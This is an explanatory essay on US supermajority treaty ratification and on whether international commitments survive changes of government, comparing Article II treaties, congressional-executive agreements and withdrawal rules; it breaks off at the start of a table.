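# Supermajority treaty ratification and whether international commitments survive changes of government

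## How states join and leave treaties

A treaty is an agreement between states that binds them under international law. Governments negotiate treaties, and in most countries the legislature then approves the important ones, usually by the same vote that passes an ordinary law. A few constitutions require a larger majority. The best-known example is the United States, where the president may join a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present agree. The delegates who wrote that rule in 1787 wanted foreign commitments to be hard to enter. Whether it also makes them hard to abandon is a separate question, which matters in practice whenever people who opposed a treaty from the start come to power.

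A turnover is a change of government that brings in people who did not make a commitment and may oppose it. A commitment is durable if, after a turnover, it stays legally in force and the state keeps carrying it out. Scholars disagree about what makes commitments durable. Some credit the high threshold for ratification, since a treaty that has won two thirds of a legislature probably has supporters in more than one party. Others put more trust in ordinary legislation, or in consent that a legislature gives in stages or on conditions. Still others think the original vote matters less than who controls the decision to leave. These arguments depend on procedures, which vary more between countries than the single word "ratification" suggests.

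### From negotiation to entry into force

Negotiators settle a text and representatives of the states sign it. For most significant treaties, signature means that the text is final and that the government intends to seek approval at home, but it does not yet bind the state. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement, sets the rules for how treaties work. (The United States signed it but never ratified it, and treats much of it as customary law, meaning law that binds through general practice.) Under the Convention, signature alone binds a state only if the treaty provides for that or the negotiating states otherwise agreed to it, which happens mostly with minor or technical agreements.

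A signatory takes on one interim duty, to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The duty ends once the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. A new government can therefore send a letter to drop a treaty that its predecessor signed but never ratified. The Bush administration did this in 2002 with the statute of the International Criminal Court, which President Clinton had signed at the end of 2000.

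Domestic approval comes next, under each state's own rules. The executive then ratifies the treaty, an international act in which it formally notifies the other parties of the state's consent. For a multilateral treaty, it does this by depositing a document with an agreed keeper, often the UN Secretary-General. Even then, the treaty may not be in force, because most multilateral treaties take effect only after a set number of ratifications. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 must be ratified by 44 named states before it takes effect, and several have still not done so.

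The US Senate votes on a resolution of ratification, the text by which it gives its advice and consent to a treaty and to which it may attach conditions. Approval empowers the president to ratify the treaty, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains, so the Senate does not itself ratify treaties, though people often say it does. The president may still decline to ratify, and nothing obliges the Senate to vote at all. Treaties, unlike bills, do not lapse when a Congress ends, so they can wait for many years. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea reached the Senate in 1994 and was still pending when Hathaway (2008), in *Treaties' End*, surveyed how the United States makes international law.

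### Who has to approve

For the same study, Hathaway and a team of researchers compiled the treaty-making rules of every country that had a constitution in 2007. The legislature's threshold for treaties matched its threshold for laws in 124 states and differed in 59, sometimes only slightly and sometimes because one chamber took no part. Only six of the 183 countries, about 3 percent, required a supermajority for treaties in general: the United States, Algeria, Burundi, Iraq, Micronesia and the Philippines. Algeria and Burundi have since adopted new constitutional texts, so the list may no longer be current.

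The count also leaves out supermajorities that apply only to special kinds of treaty. Some constitutions require one to give a human rights treaty constitutional rank. Denmark's constitution requires a five-sixths majority in parliament to transfer powers to an international authority, but if a bill wins only an ordinary majority, it goes to a referendum. A state with a low general threshold can therefore have a high one for the treaties that most limit its autonomy.

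The table compares the American rule with those of six other countries. The entries for the first five countries are based on Hathaway's data, and those for China and the United Kingdom on each country's constitutional law.

| Country | Who votes | What approval takes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Senate | Two thirds of senators present |
| Philippines | Senate | Two thirds of all senators |
| Iraq | Lower house | Two thirds of all members |
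| Slovak Republic | Single chamber | Majority of all members |
| Mexico | Senate | Simple majority |
| China | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | Majority of all members |
| United Kingdom | No approving vote | No resolution against ratification |

The British government can ratify a treaty without a vote of approval in Parliament. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, it lays the treaty before Parliament and may ratify it if neither house objects within 21 sitting days. If only the House of Lords objects, ministers can go ahead after giving their reasons. If the House of Commons objects, another 21 sitting days begin, and the Commons can object again, in principle indefinitely. Parliament must also pass a statute if the treaty requires a change in domestic law. A government with a working majority controls both steps, so British ratification is almost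 no evidence of what the opposition thinks of a treaty.

In China, the State Council, the country's cabinet, concludes treaties, and the Standing Committee, which exercises most of the legislature's powers between its annual sessions, decides whether to ratify the important ones. China's constitution also gives the Standing Committee the decision to abrogate them, so leaving takes the same approval as joining. The US Constitution has no provision on leaving treaties, and American lawyers have long argued about who may decide it.

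### The size of the blocking third

A treaty passes if at least two thirds of the senators present vote for it. When all 100 attend, approval takes 67 votes, so 34 opponents can defeat the treaty. This minority, just over one third of those voting, is called the blocking third. With 97 present, approval takes 65 votes and 33 opponents can block it. At the minimum quorum of 51, approval takes 34 votes and 18 opponents can block it.

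The US Senate's two-thirds rule counts only the senators present, so attendance can decide the outcome. A treaty with 66 supporters and 34 opponents fails if everyone attends but passes if one opponent is absent, since 66 is two thirds of 99. The Philippine rule counts all 24 senators, so approval always takes 16 votes and an absence has the same effect as a vote against. Nine absences are therefore enough to block a treaty there.

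If every US senator votes, a party with 53 seats needs 14 votes from the other side to approve a treaty, even when all its own members support it. For an ordinary bill, it would need none, or seven if opponents filibuster, a delaying tactic that 60 votes can end. The bill would also have to pass the House of Representatives. In most modern Senates, the two-thirds rule therefore means that a treaty needs cross-party support to pass, but it does not guarantee that those senators or their successors will still support the treaty ten years later.

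### Four American routes

Presidents mostly use alternatives to the Senate's two-thirds vote. An agreement made with the Senate's advice and consent is called an Article II treaty, after the part of the Constitution that describes the procedure. A congressional-executive agreement rests on an ordinary statute, passed by majorities in both chambers. A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own constitutional powers, which most commentators confine to matters such as recognising foreign governments and settling claims. All of these bind the United States internationally, as do agreements that an earlier Article II treaty authorises. A political commitment is a promise between governments that carries no obligation in international law.

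Congress approves congressional-executive agreements in two ways. In a few prominent cases, such as the North American Free Trade Agreement, it votes on a finished text. Far more often it authorises a class of agreements in advance, in general terms, and the president can then conclude one before legislators know it exists. Hathaway found only a small number of agreements between 1980 and 2000 that Congress approved after they were negotiated. Leaving out the executive agreements that most obviously rested on the president's authority alone, she counted 2,744 for those years, against 375 Article II treaties. The imbalance predates 1980. The United States made 702 Article II treaties and 11,698 executive agreements between 1939 and 1989, according to a State Department count cited in The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments in the U.S. Foreign Relations Law Restatement*.

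Presidents have since used the Senate route even less. Bill Clinton sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year, George W. Bush about 12 and Barack Obama about 5, according to Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith (2020), in *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements*. Donald Trump sent five in total in his first three and a half years. To learn the legal basis for the other agreements, the three researchers sued the State Department and obtained 5,689 memos that it had sent to Congress between 1989 and 2017. Only 374 of these, about 7 percent, cited the Constitution alone, which would make true sole executive agreements fairly rare. But that share may be too low, because the researchers judged that 37.5 percent of the other legal authorities cited gave the president no arguable power to make an agreement. Some agreements that claim authority from Congress therefore seem to rest on the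 president's own power.

The use of nonbinding political commitments has grown. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) collects more than 3,000 of them, and the collection is incomplete. Published executive agreements, meanwhile, fell from 102 in 2016 to 62 in 2022. Political commitments are attractive to presidents because they can make them on almost any subject without asking Congress. John Kerry, then secretary of state, told a House committee in 2015 that the administration had not submitted its nuclear deal with Iran as a treaty because "you can't pass a treaty anymore". A single document can also combine binding and nonbinding commitments. The Paris Agreement on climate change is a binding treaty in international law, but its drafters worded the central pledge to cut emissions so that it would not bind.

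Since late 2023 the State Department has had to report significant political commitments to Congress as well as binding agreements. From then until March 2025 it reported 311 in total, counting both kinds, according to GAO's audit for Congress, *International Commitments* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) shows that the department relied on the president's authority alone for every political commitment whose legal basis it had published through July 2026. These commitments include a memorandum signed with Iran in June 2026 and a multilateral understanding on the military use of artificial intelligence.

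Subject matter explains less of the choice of route than one might expect. Between 1980 and 2000, all 103 American extradition agreements were Article II treaties, while almost none of those on debt and postal matters were. Hathaway attributes the pattern to historical accident and politics. Arms control is a partial exception, since a federal statute prevents the president from limiting US armaments by sole executive agreement. The other country may also influence the choice. Bradley and colleagues recount that when George W. Bush proposed a nonbinding arms reduction deal, Vladimir Putin insisted on a binding one, partly to make sure that the United States was firmly committed.

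### Leaving

Under international law, a treaty binds the state regardless of who governs it. A change of government is not a ground for leaving, and under the Vienna Convention a state cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to perform a treaty. A state can lawfully leave a treaty in only a few ways.

Under Article 54, a party may withdraw from a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. Under Article 56, the presumption is that a party may not withdraw from a treaty that has no provision on withdrawal, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A party that withdraws on either ground must give at least twelve months' notice.

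A hostile new government might hope to use Article 62, which covers a fundamental change of circumstances, but its conditions are narrow. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations still to be performed. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach, or use the article to escape a treaty that fixes a boundary. After the end of communism, Hungary made this argument before the International Court of Justice in a dispute with Slovakia over a 1977 treaty to build dams on the Danube, citing profound political change among other things. The Court rejected the claim in 1997, holding that the political conditions of 1977 were not closely enough linked to the treaty's purpose.

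Few governments need Article 62, because many treaties contain a withdrawal clause. The clause usually specifies who must receive notice of withdrawal and how long after that notice the state ceases to be a party, typically three months to a year. Some clauses also bar parties from giving notice for a set period after the treaty enters into force. Under the Paris Agreement this period is three years, and withdrawal then takes a year's notice. Arms control treaties tend to require a reason instead. A party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and it must describe those events. Each party judges this for itself, so the condition requires little more than an explanation.

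A withdrawing state remains bound by the treaty during the notice period, and Article 68 of the Convention allows it to revoke its notice before it takes effect. A government elected during that period can therefore keep the state in the treaty. These rules do not apply to political commitments, although 65 percent of the formal ones that Bradley and colleagues collected contain a termination or withdrawal provision.

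### Three meanings of survival

A treaty can survive a change of government legally, meaning that the state is still a party, or in practice, meaning that the state still does what it promised. Often only one of these is true. Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which limited greenhouse gas emissions, in 2002. The government that took office in 2006 gave up on the Canadian target but kept Canada in the treaty until the end of 2012, almost seven years later. A government may also comply with a treaty its state never joined. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty on nuclear launchers in 1979, but the Senate never voted on it. Ronald Reagan campaigned against the treaty, yet as president he kept broadly to its limits until 1986.

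A state can also rejoin a treaty after leaving it. The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020 and was back in February 2021, because a new president could rejoin without asking the Senate. A study that counts only withdrawals would record this as a failed commitment, and one that looks only at membership in 2022 would miss the episode. A two-thirds rule might discourage a government from leaving, but it might also make it much harder for the next government to return if the country had to hold the vote again.

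## The view that a high ratification threshold makes commitments last

The oldest defence of the two-thirds rule is that it reassures foreign governments. John Jay wrote in *Federalist* 64, one of the essays of 1787 and 1788 that urged Americans to adopt the Constitution, that no nation would accept a bargain that bound it absolutely but bound the United States only for as long as Americans saw fit. Yoo (2011), in *Rational Treaties*, interprets Jay as believing that ending a treaty would require the president and two thirds of the Senate, just as making one does. On that reading, 34 senators could block withdrawal from a treaty, so the high threshold would directly help commitments last.

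In practice, the United States has left treaties without a two-thirds Senate vote. Congress ended the 1778 alliance with France by ordinary statute in 1798, and presidents have since left many treaties on their own authority. Anyone who argues that the threshold makes treaties last must therefore explain how it does so when leaving is easier than joining. Defenders have proposed four explanations: a two-thirds vote screens out treaties that only one party wants, a president who submits to it signals serious intent, the hearings reveal what the state will really do, and the Senate's preferences change more slowly than the presidency changes hands.

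### Screening

The opposition senators whose votes a treaty needs belong to the party most likely to govern next. If a Democratic president wins 15 Republican votes for a treaty, some of those senators may be chairing committees or sitting in the cabinet when a Republican takes over. A new president who wants to leave the treaty would then have to overrule allies who defended it in public. If the treaty had passed on Democratic votes alone, the president would have no such allies to overrule.

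Hathaway (2009), in *Presidential Power over International Law*, makes the compatible argument that it can be difficult to build political support for an agreement a president concludes behind closed doors. She values broad support, but majorities in both chambers would satisfy her, so her argument does not support a two-thirds threshold.

Yoo uses population to measure how much more support a treaty needs than a statute. In 2009 the 17 smallest states held 7.4 percent of Americans, and their 34 senators could block a treaty, so a president might need senators representing about 93 percent of the population. Yoo's figure for a statute is 84 percent, or about 90 percent once he allows for the filibuster. A treaty therefore needs only about three percentage points more than a bill that opponents filibuster. These figures are worst cases that assume small states vote together, which they do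 not, and the two smallest, Wyoming and Vermont, elect senators who agree on very little.

A yes vote is also imperfect evidence of support. Yoo notes that presidents trade favours for votes, and *The Ratification Premium* argues that dovish presidents, those with a reputation for conciliation, can escape the constraints on them by making deals with other elites. A senator who voted for a treaty in exchange for a weapons programme may not defend the treaty ten years later, particularly if the programme is secure by then.

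### Signalling

Martin (2003), in *The President and International Commitments*, asks why a president would ever choose the slow and difficult Senate procedure when an executive agreement is usually available. She answers that the difficulty is useful because foreign governments cannot see whether a president means to comply with an agreement. If only presidents who mean to comply would put up with the Senate, foreign governments can infer a president's intent from the choice of procedure.

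Suppose a foreign government gives better terms to a president it trusts, and these terms are worth 10 to a president who will keep the agreement for years but only 4 to one who plans to drop it soon. If the Senate route adds a burden of 6 on the same scale, only the committed president chooses it over an executive agreement, and the foreign government learns that the president is committed. If the added burden is 2, both kinds of president take the Senate route, and if it is 12, neither does. In either case, the foreign government can't tell from the choice which kind it is dealing with, so the theory holds only if the procedure is hard enough to deter the uncommitted president but not the committed one.

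Setear (2002), in *The President's Rational Choice of a Treaty's Preratification Pathway*, had already argued that presidents risk delay, amendment and defeat to send a credible signal. Setear also thinks this explains why they consistently send arms control agreements to the Senate alone and trade deals to both houses, a pattern that Hathaway attributes largely to history.

Martin's model predicts that the most valuable agreements will be treaties. Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, found that treaties outlast executive agreements. An earlier draft of that article describes how Martin tested her prediction on 4,953 American agreements from 1980 to 1999. She judged an agreement's value by whether it was multilateral and by the partner's total and per-person national income. She found that value, not the balance of seats in the Senate, determined whether presidents used a treaty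 or an executive agreement. This counts against the rival "evasion" hypothesis, under which presidents use treaties when they have the votes and executive agreements when they lack them. Lawrence Margolis had found support for evasion in agreements made between 1943 and 1977.

The evidence for signalling is indirect, however. A partner's income is a rough measure of an agreement's value, and a president might send important agreements to the Senate simply because senators insist. Swaine, in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, a 2019 commentary on Nyarko's article, finds that senators did insist in two of the standard examples. American senators, not the Soviet Union, forced the change from an executive agreement to a treaty for SALT II. Russia did want the 2002 arms reduction deal to be binding, but senators again demanded that it be a treaty. In a third example, the Philippines did ask for US Senate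 approval of an agreement on American bases, but the United States resisted, and the Philippine Senate then rejected the agreement. Swaine also doubts that foreign governments usually know which route a president will take before they commit themselves, and if they do not, the choice cannot influence the terms they offer.

Martin's defenders can answer that some partners clearly care whether an agreement is a treaty. She reports that allies have at times asked the United States to turn long-standing executive agreements into treaties, saying this would show long-term commitment.

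A change of government raises a different difficulty, because the signal is about the president who sent it and someone else now makes the decisions. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, adopts the political scientist James Fearon's distinction between "sinking costs" and "tying hands". A president who spends months collecting 67 votes has sunk a cost. That effort shows resolve at the time, but a successor who did not make it loses nothing by leaving. Yoo thinks that signalling theorists have conflated the two ideas. In his view, an Article II treaty gives the other side good information before the deal but weak assurance after it.

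Nyarko avoids this problem with an argument that does not depend on how hard treaties are to ratify. If presidents have habitually used treaties for promises meant to last, foreign governments will expect the next treaty to last too, and a president who wants to be believed has a reason to honour that expectation. He compares this to children who break ordinary promises but always keep a "pinky swear". The argument extends to successors, who inherit the treaty's reputation and would damage it by withdrawing. But it supports retaining a special kind of promise, whatever majority that promise requires. Nyarko also warns that signalling can do more harm than good, since presidents may have to go through the Senate merely to avoid looking uncommitted.

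Signalling also fits awkwardly with screening, because a treaty with broad support takes a president little effort to pass and so is weak evidence of the president's resolve. The United States signed the protocols admitting seven new NATO members in March 2003, and the Senate approved them in May by 96 votes to 0. Jimmy Carter, by contrast, fought for months to get the Panama Canal treaties of 1978 through, and each passed by 68 votes to 32, one vote more than it needed. His effort was a stronger signal of resolve, but the treaties had a thin margin of support. Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned in 1976 against giving up the canal, nevertheless carried them out as president. The broad coalition behind them may have helped, but so may the prospect of a crisis with Panama if he had refused.

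### Disclosure

To win the Senate's consent, an administration has to explain the treaty at public hearings of the Foreign Relations Committee, where officials testify under oath and senators ask whether the country would be better off without it. Yoo regards this testimony as part of the negotiation, because it comes after signature but before ratification. He imagines the United States and China settling a territorial dispute by dividing the land according to each side's chance of winning a war. China assumes the chances are even. If American officials then tell senators that the deal favors the United States because the true American chance was only 40 percent, Chinese leaders will also hear this and can refuse to ratify.

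Officials who mislead the Senate risk sanctions and make later agreements harder to pass, so foreign governments have some reason to believe what they tell it. Yoo thinks the process is most credible when the president's opponents control the Senate, since they ask for more and are harder to convince. For a treaty partner worried about a change of government, the opponents' questions may be the most useful part of the record because they show which obligations the next government is likely to attack.

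By Yoo's own account, though, hearings on an ordinary statute bring out the same kinds of information. The two-thirds requirement makes that information more believable because approval is politically harder to win. But the vote can also mislead. If two thirds of the Senate readily approve a treaty, the other side may suspect that it gave away too much, like a car buyer whose first offer the dealer accepts at once.

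Legislators have reasons to mislead as well. *Uncertainty and Ratification Failure* (Kibris 2010) models two negotiators who need a third party's approval but do not know what it will accept. Under certain assumptions, talks among all three never fully remove this uncertainty, because the third party has an incentive to misstate its preferences, and some agreements fail as a result. Likewise, a senator who would accept a treaty can gain by claiming otherwise if the claim leads to better terms. Hearings probably reveal more about what officials intend than about what the Senate's swing voters would accept. But those officials can testify only to their own administration's plans.

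### How many seats have to turn

Defenders looking for support that outlasts the administration point to the Senate. Senators serve six years, and voters elect only about a third of them at a time, so when a president hostile to the treaty takes office, around two thirds of senators were not on the ballot in that election. Martin has also applied the idea of audience costs to senators. These costs are the voter support that politicians lose when they back away from a public stand. A senator who voted for a treaty therefore has some reason to keep defending it.

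A simple model shows how a high ratification threshold could help a treaty last. Suppose that leaving a treaty takes 51 votes in a Senate of 100, and that every senator wants either to stay or to leave. If the treaty was approved by 67 votes to 33, 18 supporters must change their minds or be replaced by opponents before 51 senators want to leave. If it was approved by 51 votes to 49, two are enough. In general, exit becomes possible once a treaty that began with S supporters has lost S − 49 of them.

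Eighteen seats is more than the largest net gain by either party in a single Senate election since 1960, which was 12 seats in 1980. The treaty with 67 supporters would remain in force after a swing of that size, even if every seat that changed party also turned against it, but an ordinary election could end the one with 51.

The advantage shrinks over time, however, at a rate that depends on newcomers' views. Suppose that senators who stay keep their opinions and that each newcomer has a 40 percent chance of supporting the treaty. When newcomers hold a fraction f of the seats, the expected number of supporters is 67(1 − f) + 40f, or 67 − 27f. It falls to 49, the point of exit, when f reaches two thirds. For a treaty that starts with 51 supporters, it falls to 49 when f is only about 18 percent. If ten of the original senators leave every two years, this takes about 13 years for the first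 treaty and less than four for the second. If newcomers are evenly split, neither treaty is expected to reach the point of exit. A large vote at entry therefore delays exit from a treaty that is losing favour, but makes much less difference to one that is not.

Party discipline could take away most of that time. In the earlier example, the president's party has 53 seats and the other 14 votes come from the opposing party. If those 14 senators later fall in line behind a hostile president of their own party, opposition rises from 33 to 47, and opponents need four more seats for exit instead of 18. Republicans gained four in 2024. So the model supports the defenders' view only if senators who crossed party lines to approve a treaty would do so again to keep it, against their own president.

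This argument assumes that legislators decide whether to leave a treaty. If the president can withdraw alone, no Senate seats have to change hands first, and the Senate's slow turnover protects a treaty only through political pressure. Senators can criticise a withdrawal or retaliate by holding up the president's nominees and bills. Yoo expects this pressure to fade as well, because new senators may feel little attachment to treaties their predecessors approved, and he expects it to be weaker still when the president's party controls Congress. In *Creating Strong International Commitments* (2008), a reply to critics posted on the law blog Opinio Juris, Hathaway wrote that durability is not an argument for Article II treaties at all.

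### A stronger hand and fewer deals

The threshold may also affect durability before ratification, by changing the terms of the treaty. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that negotiators often gain power from being visibly unable to make concessions. An American diplomat who needs the votes of 67 senators can refuse a demand on the grounds that the Senate would reject it. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) built this idea, now known as the Schelling conjecture, into a wider theory. It describes diplomacy as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain both with each other and with their own legislators, parties and interest groups. A state's win-set is the set of agreements it could ratify, and a deal is possible only where the win-sets of both sides overlap.

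Suppose two states are dividing gains worth 100. Under majority rule, the first state's legislature will accept any share of 30 or more, and the second state's will accept 20 or more, so the first state's share can fall anywhere between 30 and 80. If the first state adopts a two-thirds rule, and the legislator whose vote decides the matter will accept no less than 50, its share must fall between 50 and 80. This excludes the deals that were worst for the first state. If it required unanimity, and its most reluctant legislator would accept no less than 85, no deal would be possible.

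American negotiators have openly used the ratification threshold in bargaining. During the Panama Canal talks, the secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that a treaty would have to be "acceptable to at least sixty-seven senators", and Carter wrote to the Panamanian leader, Omar Torrijos, that further American concessions would endanger ratification.

A treaty with better terms for the United States should give a later American government fewer reasons to leave, but it is worse for the other country, whose next government may resent it. The bargaining advantage also disappears if ratification is equally hard in both countries, according to later formal work that Yoo cites.

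Putnam acknowledges that a smaller win-set, while giving negotiators more bargaining power, leaves less room for cooperation and makes potential partners warier of dealing with the Americans. He separates voluntary defection, in which a government chooses to break its word, from involuntary defection, in which it cannot get a promise ratified. In the 1960s, American trade negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a method of valuing certain imports that raised the duty on them, but Congress refused. A two-thirds rule makes such failures more likely. Putnam adds that the United States is hard to bargain with in any case, because it is relatively self-sufficient and most of its citizens lose little when talks fail.

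The threshold therefore causes some treaties that a later government might have abandoned to fail earlier, either in the Senate or before they are signed. That spares the other side from relying on a promise that will not last. It also inflates any measure of durability that counts only treaties in force, because such a measure leaves out the treaties that never took effect.

### Easy treaties and demanding ones

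Broad support at entry might cause a treaty to survive, or it might just be a sign that the treaty requires little of its members. An agreement that burdens nobody much will attract 90 votes and give later governments no reason to leave. Swaine raises the related possibility that treaties as a class last because of how people select them. Presidents and senators may be more likely to choose the treaty form for agreements with large benefits or burdens, and those agreements may tend to last whatever their form.

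Defenders can accept much of this. The two-thirds vote helps a foreign government decide whether to rely on the United States, even if it only identifies strong treaties rather than making them strong. Defenders can also argue that the vote does more than select treaties, because a president who needs opposition votes has to change the deal to get them, and the changes may remove the terms that a later government would have attacked. But the vote is not much help to someone who wants a particular demanding treaty to last, because the treaty has to get through the Senate first, and the changes that get it through may make it less demanding.

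Recent votes suggest how hard it has become to get a treaty through the Senate. In December 2012 the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which supporters said would require no change in American law, won 61 votes to 38, five short of two thirds. That summer 34 senators, just enough to block it, had declared their opposition to the Law of the Sea Convention, and it never came to a vote. The Senate can still produce large majorities for alliances, as it did in August 2022 when it approved Finland and Sweden's entry into NATO by 95 votes to 1. The next month it voted 69 to 27, with 21 Republicans in favor, to approve an amendment phasing down a class of refrigerant gases. That vote is the best evidence that a treaty with real economic costs can pass, but American manufacturers wanted the amendment and Congress had already ordered a similar phase-down at home.

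Defenders might say that the rule works as intended, since a treaty that cannot win 14 votes from the other party would be in danger as soon as that party took power. This is a reasonable reply for treaties that split the parties on substance, but it is weaker where senators vote no mainly to deny the president a success, because a treaty that fails for that reason might have lasted. Polarisation of that kind also undermines signalling. Once winning 67 votes takes more political effort than even a committed president will make, every president uses an executive agreement or a political commitment, and foreign governments can no longer use the choice to judge how committed a president is.

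## The view that ordinary legislation is the more reliable route

In November 1993 the Senate approved the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) by 61 votes to 38. President Clinton had submitted it as a congressional-executive agreement, and the House of Representatives had already approved it by 234 votes to 200. With the same Senate vote, NAFTA would have failed as an Article II treaty, as the disability rights convention did in 2012. NAFTA stayed in force for 26 years, under four presidents, until a new agreement between the same three countries replaced it in 2020.

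Hathaway thinks the United States should make nearly all its international agreements through ordinary legislation. In *Treaties' End* she proposes that presidents negotiate a text and then ask both chambers of Congress to approve it by statute. She does not consider authorisation in advance an adequate substitute. She argues that her approach is more democratic, harder for a small minority to block, easier to enforce in American courts and harder for a later president to undo.

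### Hathaway's argument

The framers left the House out of treaty-making because they expected the Senate to be a small, discreet council that would advise the president during negotiations. The Senate had lost that role by the end of George Washington's presidency, but the House was still excluded. Treaties now deal with taxation, education and torture, subjects on which the House legislates domestically.

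In *Reflections on Treaties' End*, legal scholars David Golove and Marty Lederman agree with Hathaway about democracy and also see a practical benefit in House approval. Some treaties require the House to vote for funding or a new criminal law, and a House that has approved an agreement will probably vote for what it requires. But they consider this benefit small, because few treaties need House action, and for those that do, Congress can pass the necessary law before the president ratifies.

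Hathaway ranked the senators of 2005 and 2006 from most liberal to most conservative, using a score based on their voting records that runs from −1 to 1. The 51st senator scored 0.217 and the 67th scored 0.433. If support starts on the left, a treaty therefore needs the vote of a senator whose score is about twice as high as that of the senator a bill needs. But a bill that faces a filibuster needs the 60th senator, who scored 0.343, and this closes more than half of the gap. Comparing the 51st and 67th senators works best for trade agreements, which Congress has often considered under "fast-track" rules that forbid filibusters.

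Hathaway's argument about courts depends on a distinction between two kinds of treaty. A self-executing treaty becomes American law when the president ratifies it. Any other treaty binds the country internationally, but judges cannot enforce it until Congress passes a statute. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court found that none of the treaty obligations at issue was self-executing, which raised doubts about many others. Congress may also fail to pass the statute. The Senate consented to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste in 1992, but the United States had still not ratified it when Hathaway wrote in 2008, because Congress had not passed the accompanying law. A congressional-executive agreement can combine approval and implementation in one act, so a new president who preferred to ignore it might face a court order.

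Golove and Lederman reply in *Do Congressional-Executive Agreements Establish More Reliable Commitments Than Treaties?* (2008) that even when a commitment is made by statute, Congress still has to want it enforced. Congress approved NAFTA and the World Trade Organization agreements by statute but did not let private parties sue under either. American human rights treaties are hard to enforce because politicians wanted them that way, and the same politicians would have written any statutes used in their place.

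Hathaway's last argument is the most relevant to changes of government. When a president leaves a self-executing treaty, it loses its force in both international and domestic law. Leaving a congressional-executive agreement ends only the international obligation, because the statute remains in force until Congress repeals it. In her reply on Opinio Juris, she imagines a law under which only a new statute could return lowered tariffs to their old level, even if the agreement had ended.

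The filibuster would make such a law hard to repeal. In the earlier example, leaving a treaty took 51 votes, so a treaty approved by 67 senators was exposed once 18 of them had turned against it. If repealing a statute takes 60 votes, one passed with 60 supporters is safe until 20 of them turn. On these assumptions, the statute needs fewer votes to pass than the treaty but more defections to undo. The House and the president would also have to agree to the repeal. The protection is incomplete, however, because some budget measures are exempt from the filibuster.

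Congress could go further and forbid the president to leave the agreement without a new statute. Hathaway thinks Congress probably could not reserve the decision to leave for a vote of the two chambers alone, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot change the law without presenting a bill to the president.

### Treaties the Senate has blocked

Supporters of the two-thirds rule often point out that the Senate rarely rejects a treaty. Yoo counted only two significant rejections in the twentieth century, the Treaty of Versailles and the nuclear test ban. Hathaway counts seven in that century and 21 since the founding. Twelve of the 21 had majority support. Adding the disability convention brings the totals to 22 rejections, 13 of them with majority support.

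The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the best known of the recent defeats, is poor evidence against the two-thirds rule, because an ordinary bill with the same votes would also have failed. Clinton submitted it in September 1997, and the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48 on 13 October 1999, with one senator voting "present". Of the seven treaties Hathaway counts as rejected in the twentieth century, it is the only one that never won a majority.

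The defeat had consequences abroad much later. Russia had ratified the treaty in 2000, but in October 2023 both chambers of its parliament voted to withdraw that ratification, by 412 to 0 in the State Duma and 156 to 0 in the Federation Council. Vladimir Putin signed the law on 2 November and presented the step as matching the American position. His government said that Russia would remain a signatory and would not test unless the United States did. Putin had also signed the law ratifying the treaty, so the withdrawal did not result from a change of government.

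The disability convention is a clearer example of a treaty defeated by the threshold. Taylor, who became counsel to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee just after the vote, recounts what happened in *Senate Treatment of Select International Agreements, 2013–2018*. Every Democrat and independent voted yes, but several Republicans who had signalled support changed their minds under pressure from groups led by a home-schooling association, which wrongly claimed that the convention would interfere with parents' right to teach their children. In the next Congress the committee tried again, holding two hearings with 13 witnesses and drafting a consent with three reservations, eight understandings and two declarations to answer the critics. This settled the home-schooling issue, but opponents raised others and the convention still lacked the votes. Between 2013 and 2018 the committee's staff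 got 17 minor treaties through unanimously, partly by keeping them out of public view.

Sixty-one votes would have been enough to pass a statute in the Senate, even against a filibuster. But Republicans controlled the House in 2012, and the campaign that frightened Republican senators would have reached representatives as well. Hathaway concedes that majorities in both chambers can be harder to win than two thirds of the Senate if the chambers are far apart politically.

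The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea fits her argument better. The Foreign Relations Committee endorsed it by 19 votes to 0 in 2004 and by 17 to 4 in 2007, and George W. Bush asked the Senate to approve it, yet the full Senate has never voted on it. In 2009 and 2010 Democrats held large majorities in both chambers, so a statute would have had a real chance of passing. American governments accept most of the convention as customary law, which reduces the disadvantages of staying out, but this does not give the United States a vote in the body that regulates deep-seabed mining.

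In January 2008, 48 treaties were waiting in the Senate, the oldest a labour convention submitted in 1949. The test ban treaty was still among them, because a defeated treaty can go back to the committee. The count excludes agreements that presidents never attempted and those they signed but never submitted, such as the Kyoto Protocol. Representative Estes Kefauver complained in 1945 that fear of rejection "prevents desirable treaties from being conceived". Hathaway compares this effect to that of the presidential veto, which shapes many more bills than it blocks.

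### Approval against lifetime

If treaties last longer than statutes but win approval less often, the two routes can be compared by expected years in force, which is the chance of approval multiplied by the average life of an approved agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that a proposed agreement has a 20 percent chance of approval as a treaty and would then last 20 years on average, while as a statute it has a 60 percent chance and would last 8. The treaty route gives 0.2 × 20 = 4 expected years and the statutory route gives 0.6 × 8 = 4.8.

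The treaty in this example lasts two and a half times as long as the statute, so the statute gives more expected years in force only if it is more than two and a half times as likely to pass. It is three times as likely, at 60 percent against 20, which is a narrow margin. With the other figures unchanged, the treaty route does better if the treaty's chance of ratification rises above 24 percent or its life above 24 years, or if the statute's chance of passing falls below 50 percent or its life below 6 years and 8 months.

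| Assumption changed | Treaty route | Statutory route |
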